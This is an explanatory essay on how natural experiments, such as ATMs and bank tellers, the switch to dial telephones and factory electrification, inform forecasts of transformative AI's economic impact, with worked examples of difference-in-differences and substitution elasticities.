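# Natural experiments as evidence for forecasting the impact of transformative AI

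## What natural experiments are, and why AI forecasters use them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Economists and AI researchers have published many forecasts of that effect, but no economy has ever reached full automation, the point at which machines can do every task at competitive cost. The available evidence therefore comes from partial automation, in which machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest.

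The forecasts differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios that roughly match the range of published predictions for the United States. In these scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

Some economists respond to the lack of evidence by reasoning from theory. At a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked economists to assume that AI at least as capable as the world's brightest minds already existed, and to work out what would follow in their own fields (*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*). Others use historical data. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how much automation contributed to American growth since 1950 and used the results to simulate the coming decades. They call the simulations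 speculative but "at least grounded in evidence from historical automation."

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some people, places or periods but not others, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the affected cases with the unaffected ones. AI forecasters have drawn on several such events, including the arrival of cash machines, electrification, offshoring and the switch to remote work during the pandemic.

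### Two cities and one piece of software

Two hypothetical cities, Easton and Weston, each have 1,000 insurance clerks. Old record-keeping laws in both cities forbid software that processes claims automatically. Easton's law expires one January, on a date legislators set thirty years earlier. Weston's law has three more years to run. Two years later, Easton has 850 clerks and Weston has 950.

The software probably didn't cause all 150 of Easton's job losses. Weston lost 50 jobs without the software, perhaps because of a mild recession, and Easton would presumably have lost about 50 as well. Subtracting those 50 leaves an estimated effect of 100 lost jobs, or 10 percent of Easton's original clerks. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

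The economists David Card and Alan Krueger used the same logic to study the minimum wage. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees, according to *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's summary of the research behind that year's economics prize.

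### What the comparison assumes

We can interpret the difference as the effect of the software only if several assumptions hold. Economists call these identifying assumptions, and the data cannot fully test them.

The first is that the shock is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. An expiry date set thirty years ago probably satisfies this. If Easton's legislators had instead repealed the law because local insurers were already in trouble, the insurers' decline would have been a cause of the software's arrival as well as a possible effect. A researcher's confidence on this point depends on how the shock was assigned, which varies between studies, as Titiunik (2020) shows in *Natural Experiments*. After the 2002 election, Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to settle who would serve two years and who would serve four, so nothing about a senator could affect the result.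 In Copenhagen in 1996, officials chose four of the city's fifteen districts for an experiment in local government because they thought those four represented the city well, so the choice depended on the districts' characteristics. Titiunik argues that cases like Copenhagen differ in kind from randomized experiments, because the researcher never knows what chance each district had of selection.

Second, the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock. Suppose Easton's largest insurer had been planning to shrink anyway, so the city would have lost 120 clerks even without the software. The true effect is then 30 jobs, but the comparison still shows 100. Researchers can't observe what would have happened if Easton had kept its law. They can check whether the two cities moved together in earlier years. It is reassuring if they did, but an unrelated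 divergence could still have begun at the same time as the shock. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) adds a "no anticipation" condition, which requires that the groups not respond to the shock before it happens. If Easton's insurers stopped hiring a year before the law lapsed because they knew the date, the starting figure of 1,000 already includes part of the effect.

The shock must also act only through the stated channel, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. If the lapsed law had also kept insurers from mailing files to cheaper contractors in other regions, the 100 lost jobs would reflect both software and outsourcing, and the comparison could not separate them. Borusyak and Hull name the exclusion restriction, along with as-good-as-random variation, as the justification for treating an event as an instrument.

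An instrument is an outside event that changes how many people or firms receive a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The researcher estimates the treatment's effect by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in treatment that the event produced. Suppose insurers employing half of Easton's insurance clerks adopted the software after the law lapsed, while no insurers in Weston did. A 10 percent fall in insurance clerks across Easton, divided by one half, implies a 20 percent fall at the insurers that adopted.

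A spillover, meaning an effect of the shock on the comparison group, causes a different problem. Suppose the software lets Easton's insurers cut their prices and win customers from Weston, so that the software caused 30 of Weston's 50 job losses. The recession accounts for only 20 job losses in each city. The software then destroyed 130 jobs in Easton and 30 in Weston, 160 in all, but the comparison still gives 100. That is the relative effect, or how much more the exposed city changed than the less exposed one. A forecaster usually wants the aggregate effect, or how much the whole economy changed.

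A regional comparison can show a gain even when the national effect is zero. *Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) describes a case where the government subsidizes employers in one region while the national workforce is fixed and workers move freely. Employment in the subsidized region rises, but national employment does not change, because every worker the region gained came from somewhere else. Using many small regions does not solve this. The loss to each one becomes too small to distort the comparison, but the losses still add up to the entire gain. National policy can widen the gap between regional and national effects further. A central bank would not change interest rates over Easton's clerks, but it might if every office in the country were cutting staff at once.

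Finally, the estimate is local, meaning it holds for the people, tasks and size of change that the shock involved. The 20 percent figure describes insurers that adopted the software because the law lapsed, and is weak evidence about firms that would have refused it anyway. In a study of American schooling, Joshua Angrist and Krueger used birth dates as an instrument, because children born early in the year could legally leave school with less education than those born later. They estimated that an extra year of school raised earnings by 9 percent, but according to the Nobel Prize summary, that figure applies only to people who left school when the rules let them.

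The size of a shock matters as much as who it affected. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans emigrated to the United States within a few months, and many settled in Miami, whose labor force grew by around 7 percent. Card found no fall in wages or rise in unemployment among less educated residents relative to four comparison cities. The research group Epoch AI has published scenarios where AI multiplies the number of remote workers in the US economy by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Using a past estimate to predict something in another setting is called transfer, and transferring Card's result to these scenarios would mean applying it to an increase in workers several orders of magnitude larger.

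### The elasticity of substitution

To get from a small change to a very large one, forecasters need to know how easily one input replaces another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. Epoch AI uses a standard formula to ask what would happen if AI did all the work that a person can do from home on a computer:

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of work that cannot be done remotely, and α is the weight on remote work. (Epoch AI also multiplies the result by a general technology level, which makes no difference to the example below.)

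Set α at one half, so that the two kinds of work start with equal shares, and let R, N and Y all equal 1. Then hold N fixed and increase R. The formula gives these levels of output:

| Increase in R | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| Doubling | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Hundredfold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and a hundredfold rise in R gives 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or just under 2. Even an infinite amount of remote work would give only 2, because the work that people must do in person has become a bottleneck, an input that limits total output however abundant the others become. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the same increase gives (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. When σ is 1, the formula's limiting form is √(R × N), which gives 10.

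The top row of the table shows that after a 10 percent increase in R, output is almost identical in an economy with a severe bottleneck and an economy with none, so it is hard to learn σ from how output responds to a modest historical shock. Pay is more informative. If employers pay each kind of work what it adds to output, the same increase lowers the relative pay of remote workers by about 17 percent when σ is 0.5 and by about 5 percent when σ is 2. But even a good estimate from pay data would leave open whether σ stays constant however far R rises, as the formula assumes, because nobody has watched an economy absorb a hundredfold increase in a major kind of work.

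Much of the dispute over AI and growth depends on the value of σ. Epoch AI assumes that 34 percent of work is remote and calculates that automating all of it would roughly double US GDP if σ is 0.5 and multiply it more than tenfold if σ is 10. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenarios, citing a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates fall on both sides of one.

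Jones and Tonetti also put σ below one. They call the resulting bottlenecks "weak links" because the weakest task limits total output. In the later version of their paper, they find that machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so the tasks left to people hold back everything else. In the January 2026 draft, growth accelerates, but output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than without the acceleration. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to such weak links.

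A low σ does not rule out accelerating growth, though. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Full automation would also remove the bottlenecks of human labor. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that once machines can replace workers completely, including in making more machines, accumulating machines drives exponential growth even without technological progress. Scarce natural resources could still slow that growth.

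### What forecasters want from past shocks

Which evidence is relevant depends on how transformative AI is defined, and definitions vary. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and offered a more detailed test. One way to pass it is for AI to be able to do the tasks that account for more than half of world wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, instead defines transformative AI by its results, with a threshold of productivity growth at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

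An AI system could pass Karnofsky's test but miss the productivity threshold. In the equal-shares example with σ at 0.5, automating half of all work doubles output but raises it no further. If the doubling takes ten years, growth averages about 7 percent a year, but if it takes forty, growth averages under 2 percent, which would look ordinary.

Speed is therefore a separate forecasting question. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from doing a modest share of valuable work to doing nearly all of it, with the growth that follows. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson distinguishes this measure of capability from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effects, which also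 depends on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. Most historical shocks are evidence about impact. We can't learn how fast AI models will improve from the history of the electric motor, but we may learn something about how long factories take to reorganize around a new machine.

Forecasters look for three things in these shocks, and each corresponds to an input in the model by Korinek and colleagues. The first is how fast a technology spreads. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, used electrification and farm tractors to argue that this can take decades. The second is where displaced workers go. In the model, how much unemployment AI causes depends heavily on how hard it is for workers to change occupations, such as from software engineer to electrician, and past waves of job loss are the main evidence on this. The third is how soon bottlenecks limit growth, which forecasters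 assess by estimating σ. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Epoch AI reads the pandemic as evidence that remote and in-person work substitute for each other easily, with σ well above one.

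## Automating one occupation: cash machines and telephone exchanges

People who doubt that AI will cause lasting unemployment often point to bank tellers. Cash machines (ATMs) took over much of what tellers did, yet the number of tellers rose for decades. US Vice President J. D. Vance told this story when an interviewer asked about AI and obsolescence, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, cited it in 2017. In August 2026, Vanguard's chief economist described AI's effect on jobs as "still in an ATM phase" (Schickling 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*).

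The evidence on bank tellers covers one occupation across a whole country, with no comparison group. Machines replaced telephone operators one city at a time, which allows a much better test because researchers can compare cities that had automated with cities that had not.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first American ATM in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The country had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. David Oks writes in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) that banks wanted them because a transaction cost 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. In 2011 President Obama used ATMs as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with fewer workers.

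The economist James Bessen argued the opposite in his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, and most people who tell the story now repeat his account. Oks quotes a summary by the labor economist David Autor. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by more than a third because machines handled much of the cash. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent. The remaining tellers spent more time selling credit cards, loans and other services. Nationally, teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

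If staffing per urban branch fell by exactly a third and the number of urban branches rose by exactly 40 percent, urban branches employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988 (0.67 × 1.4 = 0.93). The number of branches would have had to rise by 50 percent to keep teller employment level. The increase in branches therefore explains why teller jobs did not collapse, but the growth in the national total probably came mostly from other years or from branches outside cities.

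The bigger problem for a forecaster is that nobody knows how many tellers there would have been without ATMs. Over the same period, American lawmakers loosened the rules on where banks could open branches, and Autor says this also contributed to the growth in branches. The national totals are consistent with either explanation for the 40 percent rise in urban branches. If deregulation alone would have produced the whole rise, teller jobs in cities would have grown by 40 percent without ATMs, and the machines eliminated a third of those jobs. If the whole rise happened because ATMs made branches cheaper to run, the machines eliminated only 7 percent.

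Bessen's figures can't separate the two because they describe only a national trend. A natural experiment would need a comparison group, such as cities that received ATMs late for reasons unrelated to how fast their banks were growing.

### Tellers after the smartphone

Oks argues that the ATM story leaves out the later fall in the number of full-time tellers, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. ATMs had saturated the market long before, so he attributes the decline to mobile banking, which the iPhone made practical. ATMs did some of the tellers' tasks in branches that customers still visited, whereas banking apps gave customers little reason to visit. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

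Oks expects AI to displace few workers as long as companies slot it into jobs designed for people, because the rest of the organization keeps creating work that needs a person. He expects it to displace many more once companies organize themselves around it, as banks did around the phone.

His figures are correct for the series he used. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the same numbers. But that series comes from a household survey and leaves out part-time tellers, who were about 27 percent of the occupation around 2010, according to an archived edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The Bureau also publishes counts of tellers of all hours, based on employer data:

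| Year | Full-time tellers (household survey) | All tellers (employer data) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 342,000 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 332,000 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 225,000 | 423,570 |
| 2022 | 164,000 | 352,440 |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,200 |

From 2010 to 2022 the full-time household series fell by 51 percent and the broader count by 37 percent. The broader count has nearly leveled off since 2022. The household series is also erratic. It dropped from 332,000 to 283,000 between 2010 and 2011, so starting from 2011 would give a fall of 42 percent. A commenter on the forum Hacker News (2026) complained that the vertical axis of Oks's chart does not start at zero, which makes a halving look like a collapse.

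The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in teller employment to phone banking. Oks writes that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, which is true of full-time tellers. But the broader count fell from 607,960 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* to 560,000 in 2010, before most customers could have banked by phone. The financial crisis is a likely cause. Nearly half of the fall in Oks's series came after 2019, when the pandemic closed branches and kept customers at home.

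One of Oks's readers asked why online banking, already fairly common by 2005, had not had the same effect then, when teller numbers were still rising. The reader suggested that phone apps arrived before most people had switched to banking by computer, and that banks could use app notifications to do the selling that tellers used to do. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the 2003 Check 21 Act with helping to make it possible to deposit checks by phone.

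Oks's argument therefore has the same weakness as the one it corrects, because he has no comparison group. Smartphones reached the whole country within a few years, alongside a banking crisis and then a pandemic. He notes that most branch closures happened in wealthier areas, which took up digital banking first. This allows a partial comparison, but wealthier areas differ from poorer ones in many other ways. His explanation is plausible, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics broadly shares it. The current edition of the Bureau's *Tellers* projects a further 13 percent fall in teller employment by 2035 and cites online banking, fewer branches and more capable ATMs. Nobody has measured how much of the decline each cause produced.

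Oks also disputes Vance's claim that the country has "more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created," saying there are far fewer. The Bureau's broader count for 2025 is 339,200, and the Ford School's figure for 1970 is just under 300,000. These figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but they do not support "far fewer." Total US employment has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are now a much smaller share of it.

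This kind of forecast is hard. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers, but it badly underestimated the effect. Its projections for 2010 to 2020 showed teller employment rising 1 percent, to 567,300. In May 2020 the Bureau counted 423,570 tellers, about a quarter fewer than projected.

### The switch to dial telephones

In the early days of the telephone, an operator at the local exchange asked callers whom they wanted and plugged a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, in exchanges serving over half the network.

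Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities switched to dial service in different years. AT&T's records covered only the larger cities, so they also searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of dial service starting. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, because a city of that size usually converted all at once, in a physical changeover that took a few minutes. By the 1940 census, 261 of these cities had dial service, and the rest served as a comparison group.

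The design relies on cities having changed to dial at different times. Lawrence and Lowell, two Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart, changed in December 1924 and March 1939 respectively. For about fourteen years, young women looking for work in Lawrence were in a city that needed few operators, while Lowell's exchange still relied on them.

AT&T's managers didn't choose cities at random. Larger cities went first, because manual switching became unmanageable as the number of subscribers grew. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compare cities of similar size, using the equation

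Y_it = β·Post_it + ζ_i + η_t + φ·X_it + ε_it

Y_it is an outcome in city i at census t, such as the share of young women with jobs. Post_it is 1 if the city already had dial service and 0 otherwise. ζ_i captures lasting differences between cities, η_t captures changes between censuses that affected every city, X_it is a control for population whose effect can differ from census to census, and ε_it is whatever remains. β is the difference-in-differences estimate. (In the full version, the city and census terms also vary with age.) The event study for operator jobs replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each interval before and after the switch, which shows whether the cities were diverging beforehand and how quickly the effect appeared.

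The main outcomes are measured for white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators. After a city switched, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, almost immediately and permanently. Those jobs were only about 2 percent of the group's employment at any one time, but turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so a much larger share of women worked as operators at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected generations.

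Despite this, the estimated share of young women with jobs did not fall. It changed by 0.03 percentage points, on a base of about 40 percent. But the standard error is 0.43 points, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of this population, so the estimate cannot rule out a fall in employment as large as the whole loss of operator jobs at the usual 5 percent level. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can reject a fall of that size only at just above the 10 percent level.

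The estimate of zero effect is more believable because other jobs grew at the same time. Among working young women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties were more likely to move into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while those under 21 more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. Wages show no clear decline, but the wage data are limited, and a change of 10 percent in either direction would be hard to detect.

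Feigenbaum and Gross test most of the other possible explanations for stable employment. AT&T does not appear to have automated where a strong job market would have limited the harm, since employment was not rising unusually fast in cities about to switch. Controlling for expected job growth also leaves the results unchanged. Local populations kept growing, which is evidence against young women having moved away. The numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not jump when dial service arrived, as they might have if electricity or motor vehicles had arrived at the same time.

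The city comparison also shows that national totals can mislead. Between 1920 and 1930, the share of Bell telephones with a dial rose from almost nothing to 32 percent, while the number of operators in the telephone industry nationwide rose from about 135,000 to 182,000. On these figures alone, telephones resemble ATMs, with jobs growing as the machines spread. Operator jobs grew because the telephone network was expanding quickly and most of it was still manual. In the cities that had switched to dial, most of the exchange jobs open to young women had gone.

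### What happened to the existing operators

Measuring what happened to the women who already had the jobs takes a separate test, which follows the same people over time. Historians usually do this by matching names between censuses, which works badly for women who changed their names at marriage. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where users build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. This let them trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later.

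They matched about three-quarters of these operators with working women from the same neighborhood who were similar in age, race, marital status and whether they had children, with an average of nearly five matches per operator. They then compared the gap between operators and their neighbors in cities that switched with the same gap in cities that didn't. A local slump that hurt all working women would affect operators and their neighbors alike, so it would not distort the result.

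Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators a decade later. That is a drop of about a third, because most young operators left the job within ten years anyway. Women who had made a career of the job lost the most, and operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. They were also somewhat more likely to have left the city.

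A smaller contemporary survey had similar findings. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs to dial telephones in two cities. A year later 51 had found work, 18 of them back with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and were earning less.

So young women who started looking for work after automation did about as well as they would have without it, but experienced operators did worse. A forecaster who measures only total employment would miss the harm to them, and an AI system that automated an occupation quickly would put many people in their position.

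### Where the new jobs came from

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers, such as doctors who wanted a stenographer to take patient notes, had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff and could now hire. The new jobs didn't come from cheaper telephone service. AT&T usually raised its rates when it introduced dialing, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the technology saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

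This fits a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation frees up workers, giving firms a reason to invent new tasks for them. The evidence is indirect because the census records occupations and industries, not the tasks people did. Restaurant work grew more than secretarial work but did not spread into new industries in the same way.

The women who would have become operators also had unusually good alternatives. Office work was expanding rapidly, and the share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly 50 percent by 1950. Many employers preferred to hire young, white, American-born women, and AT&T did not employ Black operators until after 1940. The result is an estimate for this group in this period, and a group with fewer options might have fared worse.

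The effect also depended on the local economy. In the cities where the economy shrank most at the start of the Great Depression, the switch to dial did reduce young women's employment, and the fall was larger where the slump was deeper. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well.

### Why the switch took sixty years

Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why a company with ample money, its own equipment factory and full knowledge of the technology took so long.

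Part of the answer is that operators did more than connect calls, and the rest of the business was organized around them. They timed calls, wrote the tickets AT&T used for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number or had a bad line. Callers asked for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial those names until AT&T put letters beside the numbers. The company also had to design new telephones, print new directories, rewire or replace buildings, hire mechanics, persuade regulators to approve new prices, and teach the public to dial, partly through newspaper campaigns and advertisements in movie theaters.

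Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why this can block automation entirely. A company carries out several activities, and one shared task, such as connecting calls, is part of all of them. Automating a task saves money, and so does using the same kind of technology for tasks that have to fit together. In the model, the cost of one activity is

g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γ₁) − β·[γ₀ = γ₁]

γ₀ is 1 if the company has automated the shared task and 0 if it has not, and γ₁ is the same for the activity's own task. α is the saving from automating both tasks. β is the benefit of a match, which the company gets only when both are manual or both are automated. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the earlier equation.)

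If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 with everything manual. Automating only the shared task saves 0.1 but loses the match, so the cost rises to 0.90. Automating both tasks lowers it to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than half of α, automating the shared task alone raises the cost, even if the machine is free. Automating everything can pay, but only if the savings cover the fixed cost of changing every task, so the company waits until the technology is good enough and then changes many tasks at once.

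Differences in city size explain most of the remaining delay. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so an exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in big cities but stayed cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but neither lasted long enough to explain the rest of the delay.

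AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a competitor might have pushed it to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators let the company raise its rates to pay for new equipment, and splitting the market would have left each firm with less scale to justify the cost. They also note that the United Kingdom and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, finished automating their exchanges in 1976 and 1991. But those were also slow adoptions by a single dominant provider, so they don't show what competition would have done.

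AT&T took sixty years to convert its last small exchange to dial service. But 32 percent of its telephones had a dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, so most subscribers had the technology within about twenty years of the first installation. For forecasting output, the twenty years matter more than the sixty, because the last exchanges to convert were the ones where the machines saved least.

Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that similar dependencies between tasks help explain why AI had not yet caused a wave of automation when they wrote. Their evidence comes from one company and one task, so it is better evidence that these dependencies delay automation than of how long the delay lasts. Oks accepts that reorganizing work around a new technology has always taken time, but expects the delay to be shorter with AI because it will eventually be able to build the new arrangements itself, whereas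 AT&T's engineers had to work out the numbering plan, billing and training themselves.

### What it takes for the jobs to survive

Both cases are reassuring only under certain conditions. Tellers kept their jobs while demand for branches grew fast enough to make up for the smaller staff in each one, but their numbers fell once customers stopped visiting. The generation after the operators found work in offices and restaurants instead of at the telephone company, but their employment fell in cities where the Depression had destroyed those jobs.

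Under partial automation, workers can still benefit from growing demand or move to other occupations. Growing demand helps them only if people still do some of the extra work, and other occupations can absorb them only if machines have not taken over those jobs too. Under full automation, machines could do the work of both the additional tellers and the secretaries.

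## A general-purpose technology spreading: electrification

Unlike cash machines and dial telephones, which each changed one occupation, electricity changed most occupations because it is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further inventions.

Forecasters cite electricity mainly as evidence that a new technology can take decades to affect the economy. Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and two years later electric motors were driving factory machinery. But in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Manufacturing productivity growth did not speed up until around 1920. If AI follows the same pattern, its main economic effects could be decades away. Whether AI will follow it depends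 on what held electricity back, and economists disagree about that.

### David's explanation of the delay

In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why American companies' heavy spending on computers had so little effect on the productivity statistics. He pointed out that the microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, as Edison's power stations had been in 1900. An economist in 1900 could have complained that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, also had little effect on productivity.

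David's explanation starts with how factories used power before electricity, which Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

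The first factories to buy electric motors kept this arrangement. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers put the motors in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Large factories often had little reason to switch in the early 1890s, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and electricity was expensive. In the next stage, called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines.

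The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Builders no longer needed heavy ceilings to hold up the shafts, or several stories to keep the shafts short. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the rest.

Unit drive worked best in a new kind of building, and David argued that this explains most of the forty-year delay between the first power stations and the productivity gains. Owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. Those who added motors to old buildings often kept the belts and engines as idle capacity, so their capital grew faster than their output. Architects and engineers learned to design the new factories one site at a time. Rivals could copy what they learned, so nobody had much incentive to pay for the learning. Electricity also stayed expensive until about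 1914–17.

The figures for American manufacturing that Devine reports fit this timing. Each column is an index, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 270 | 184 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 426 | 256 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 598 | 320 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 980 | 305 | 322 | 75 |

In the 1920s, output rose by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half. David calculated that total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. The spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half of that acceleration.

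These are national and industry totals, and the explanations for the delay come largely from engineers' accounts. Like the cash machine story, the argument has no comparison group. Congress also restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, which gave manufacturers another reason to save labor. Slow change in the national totals could mean that each factory needed decades to learn how to use electricity, or that most factories could not buy cheap electricity until late.

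### Factories near hydroelectric plants

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to separate these possibilities. Hydroelectric plants produced electricity much more cheaply than most alternatives, but early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's location determined whether it could get cheap electricity. The paper uses census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 urban areas.

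Industries also differed in how much they stood to gain. In 1890 flour mills and paper makers used a lot of mechanical power for each dollar of output, while makers of clothing and artificial flowers used very little. The design combines the two differences:

Δlog(y)_ict = γ_t·HP_i·Prox_c + θ_it + θ_ct + ε_ict

The left side is the growth of an outcome, such as output per worker, in industry i and county c between 1890 and year t. HP_i is the industry's power use in 1890, and Prox_c is 1 if a large hydroelectric plant operated within 70 kilometers of the county's center in 1912. θ_it removes anything that affected an industry everywhere, θ_ct removes anything that affected every industry in a county, and ε_ict is the remaining variation.

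Suppose output per worker rose 60 percent in flour and 40 percent in clothing in a county near a plant, and 45 and 35 percent in a county far from one. The gap between the industries is 20 points in the first county and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect is 10 points.

Fiszbein and colleagues compare an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. Being near a hydroelectric plant raised the first industry's output per worker by about 4 percent relative to the second by 1900 and by about 11 percent by 1920, and the advantage lasted until 1940. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, factories in power-intensive industries near the plants had also reorganized, with more capital per worker, more kinds of occupation, more production workers and fewer craftsmen.

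On this account, the main obstacle was the supply of cheap power. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location as most earlier researchers had, the gains did not appear until 1930. They also found that 10 percent of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity by 1895, which suggests some complementary inventions were available early.

The evidence is much stronger for gains by 1920 than for gains by 1900. Once Fiszbein and colleagues adjust for each industry's local productivity in 1890, the 1900 estimate is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Their main measure also uses plants that existed in 1912. When they use only counties that had a plant in 1900, the 1900 gain vanishes, though they consider the 1900 list less reliable. A gain that early would also be surprising because factories used so little electricity. If the well-supported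 gains date from 1920, they came about ten years before gains appear in the national comparison, rather than twenty or thirty.

Both sides cite the same cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina. Devine uses it as an example of electricity merely replacing a long cable between the river and the factory. Fiszbein and colleagues use it as an example of fast adaptation, because General Electric designed motors for it that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built. Both descriptions can be true, because the engineers solved a hard problem quickly but the mill didn't change how it distributed power inside.

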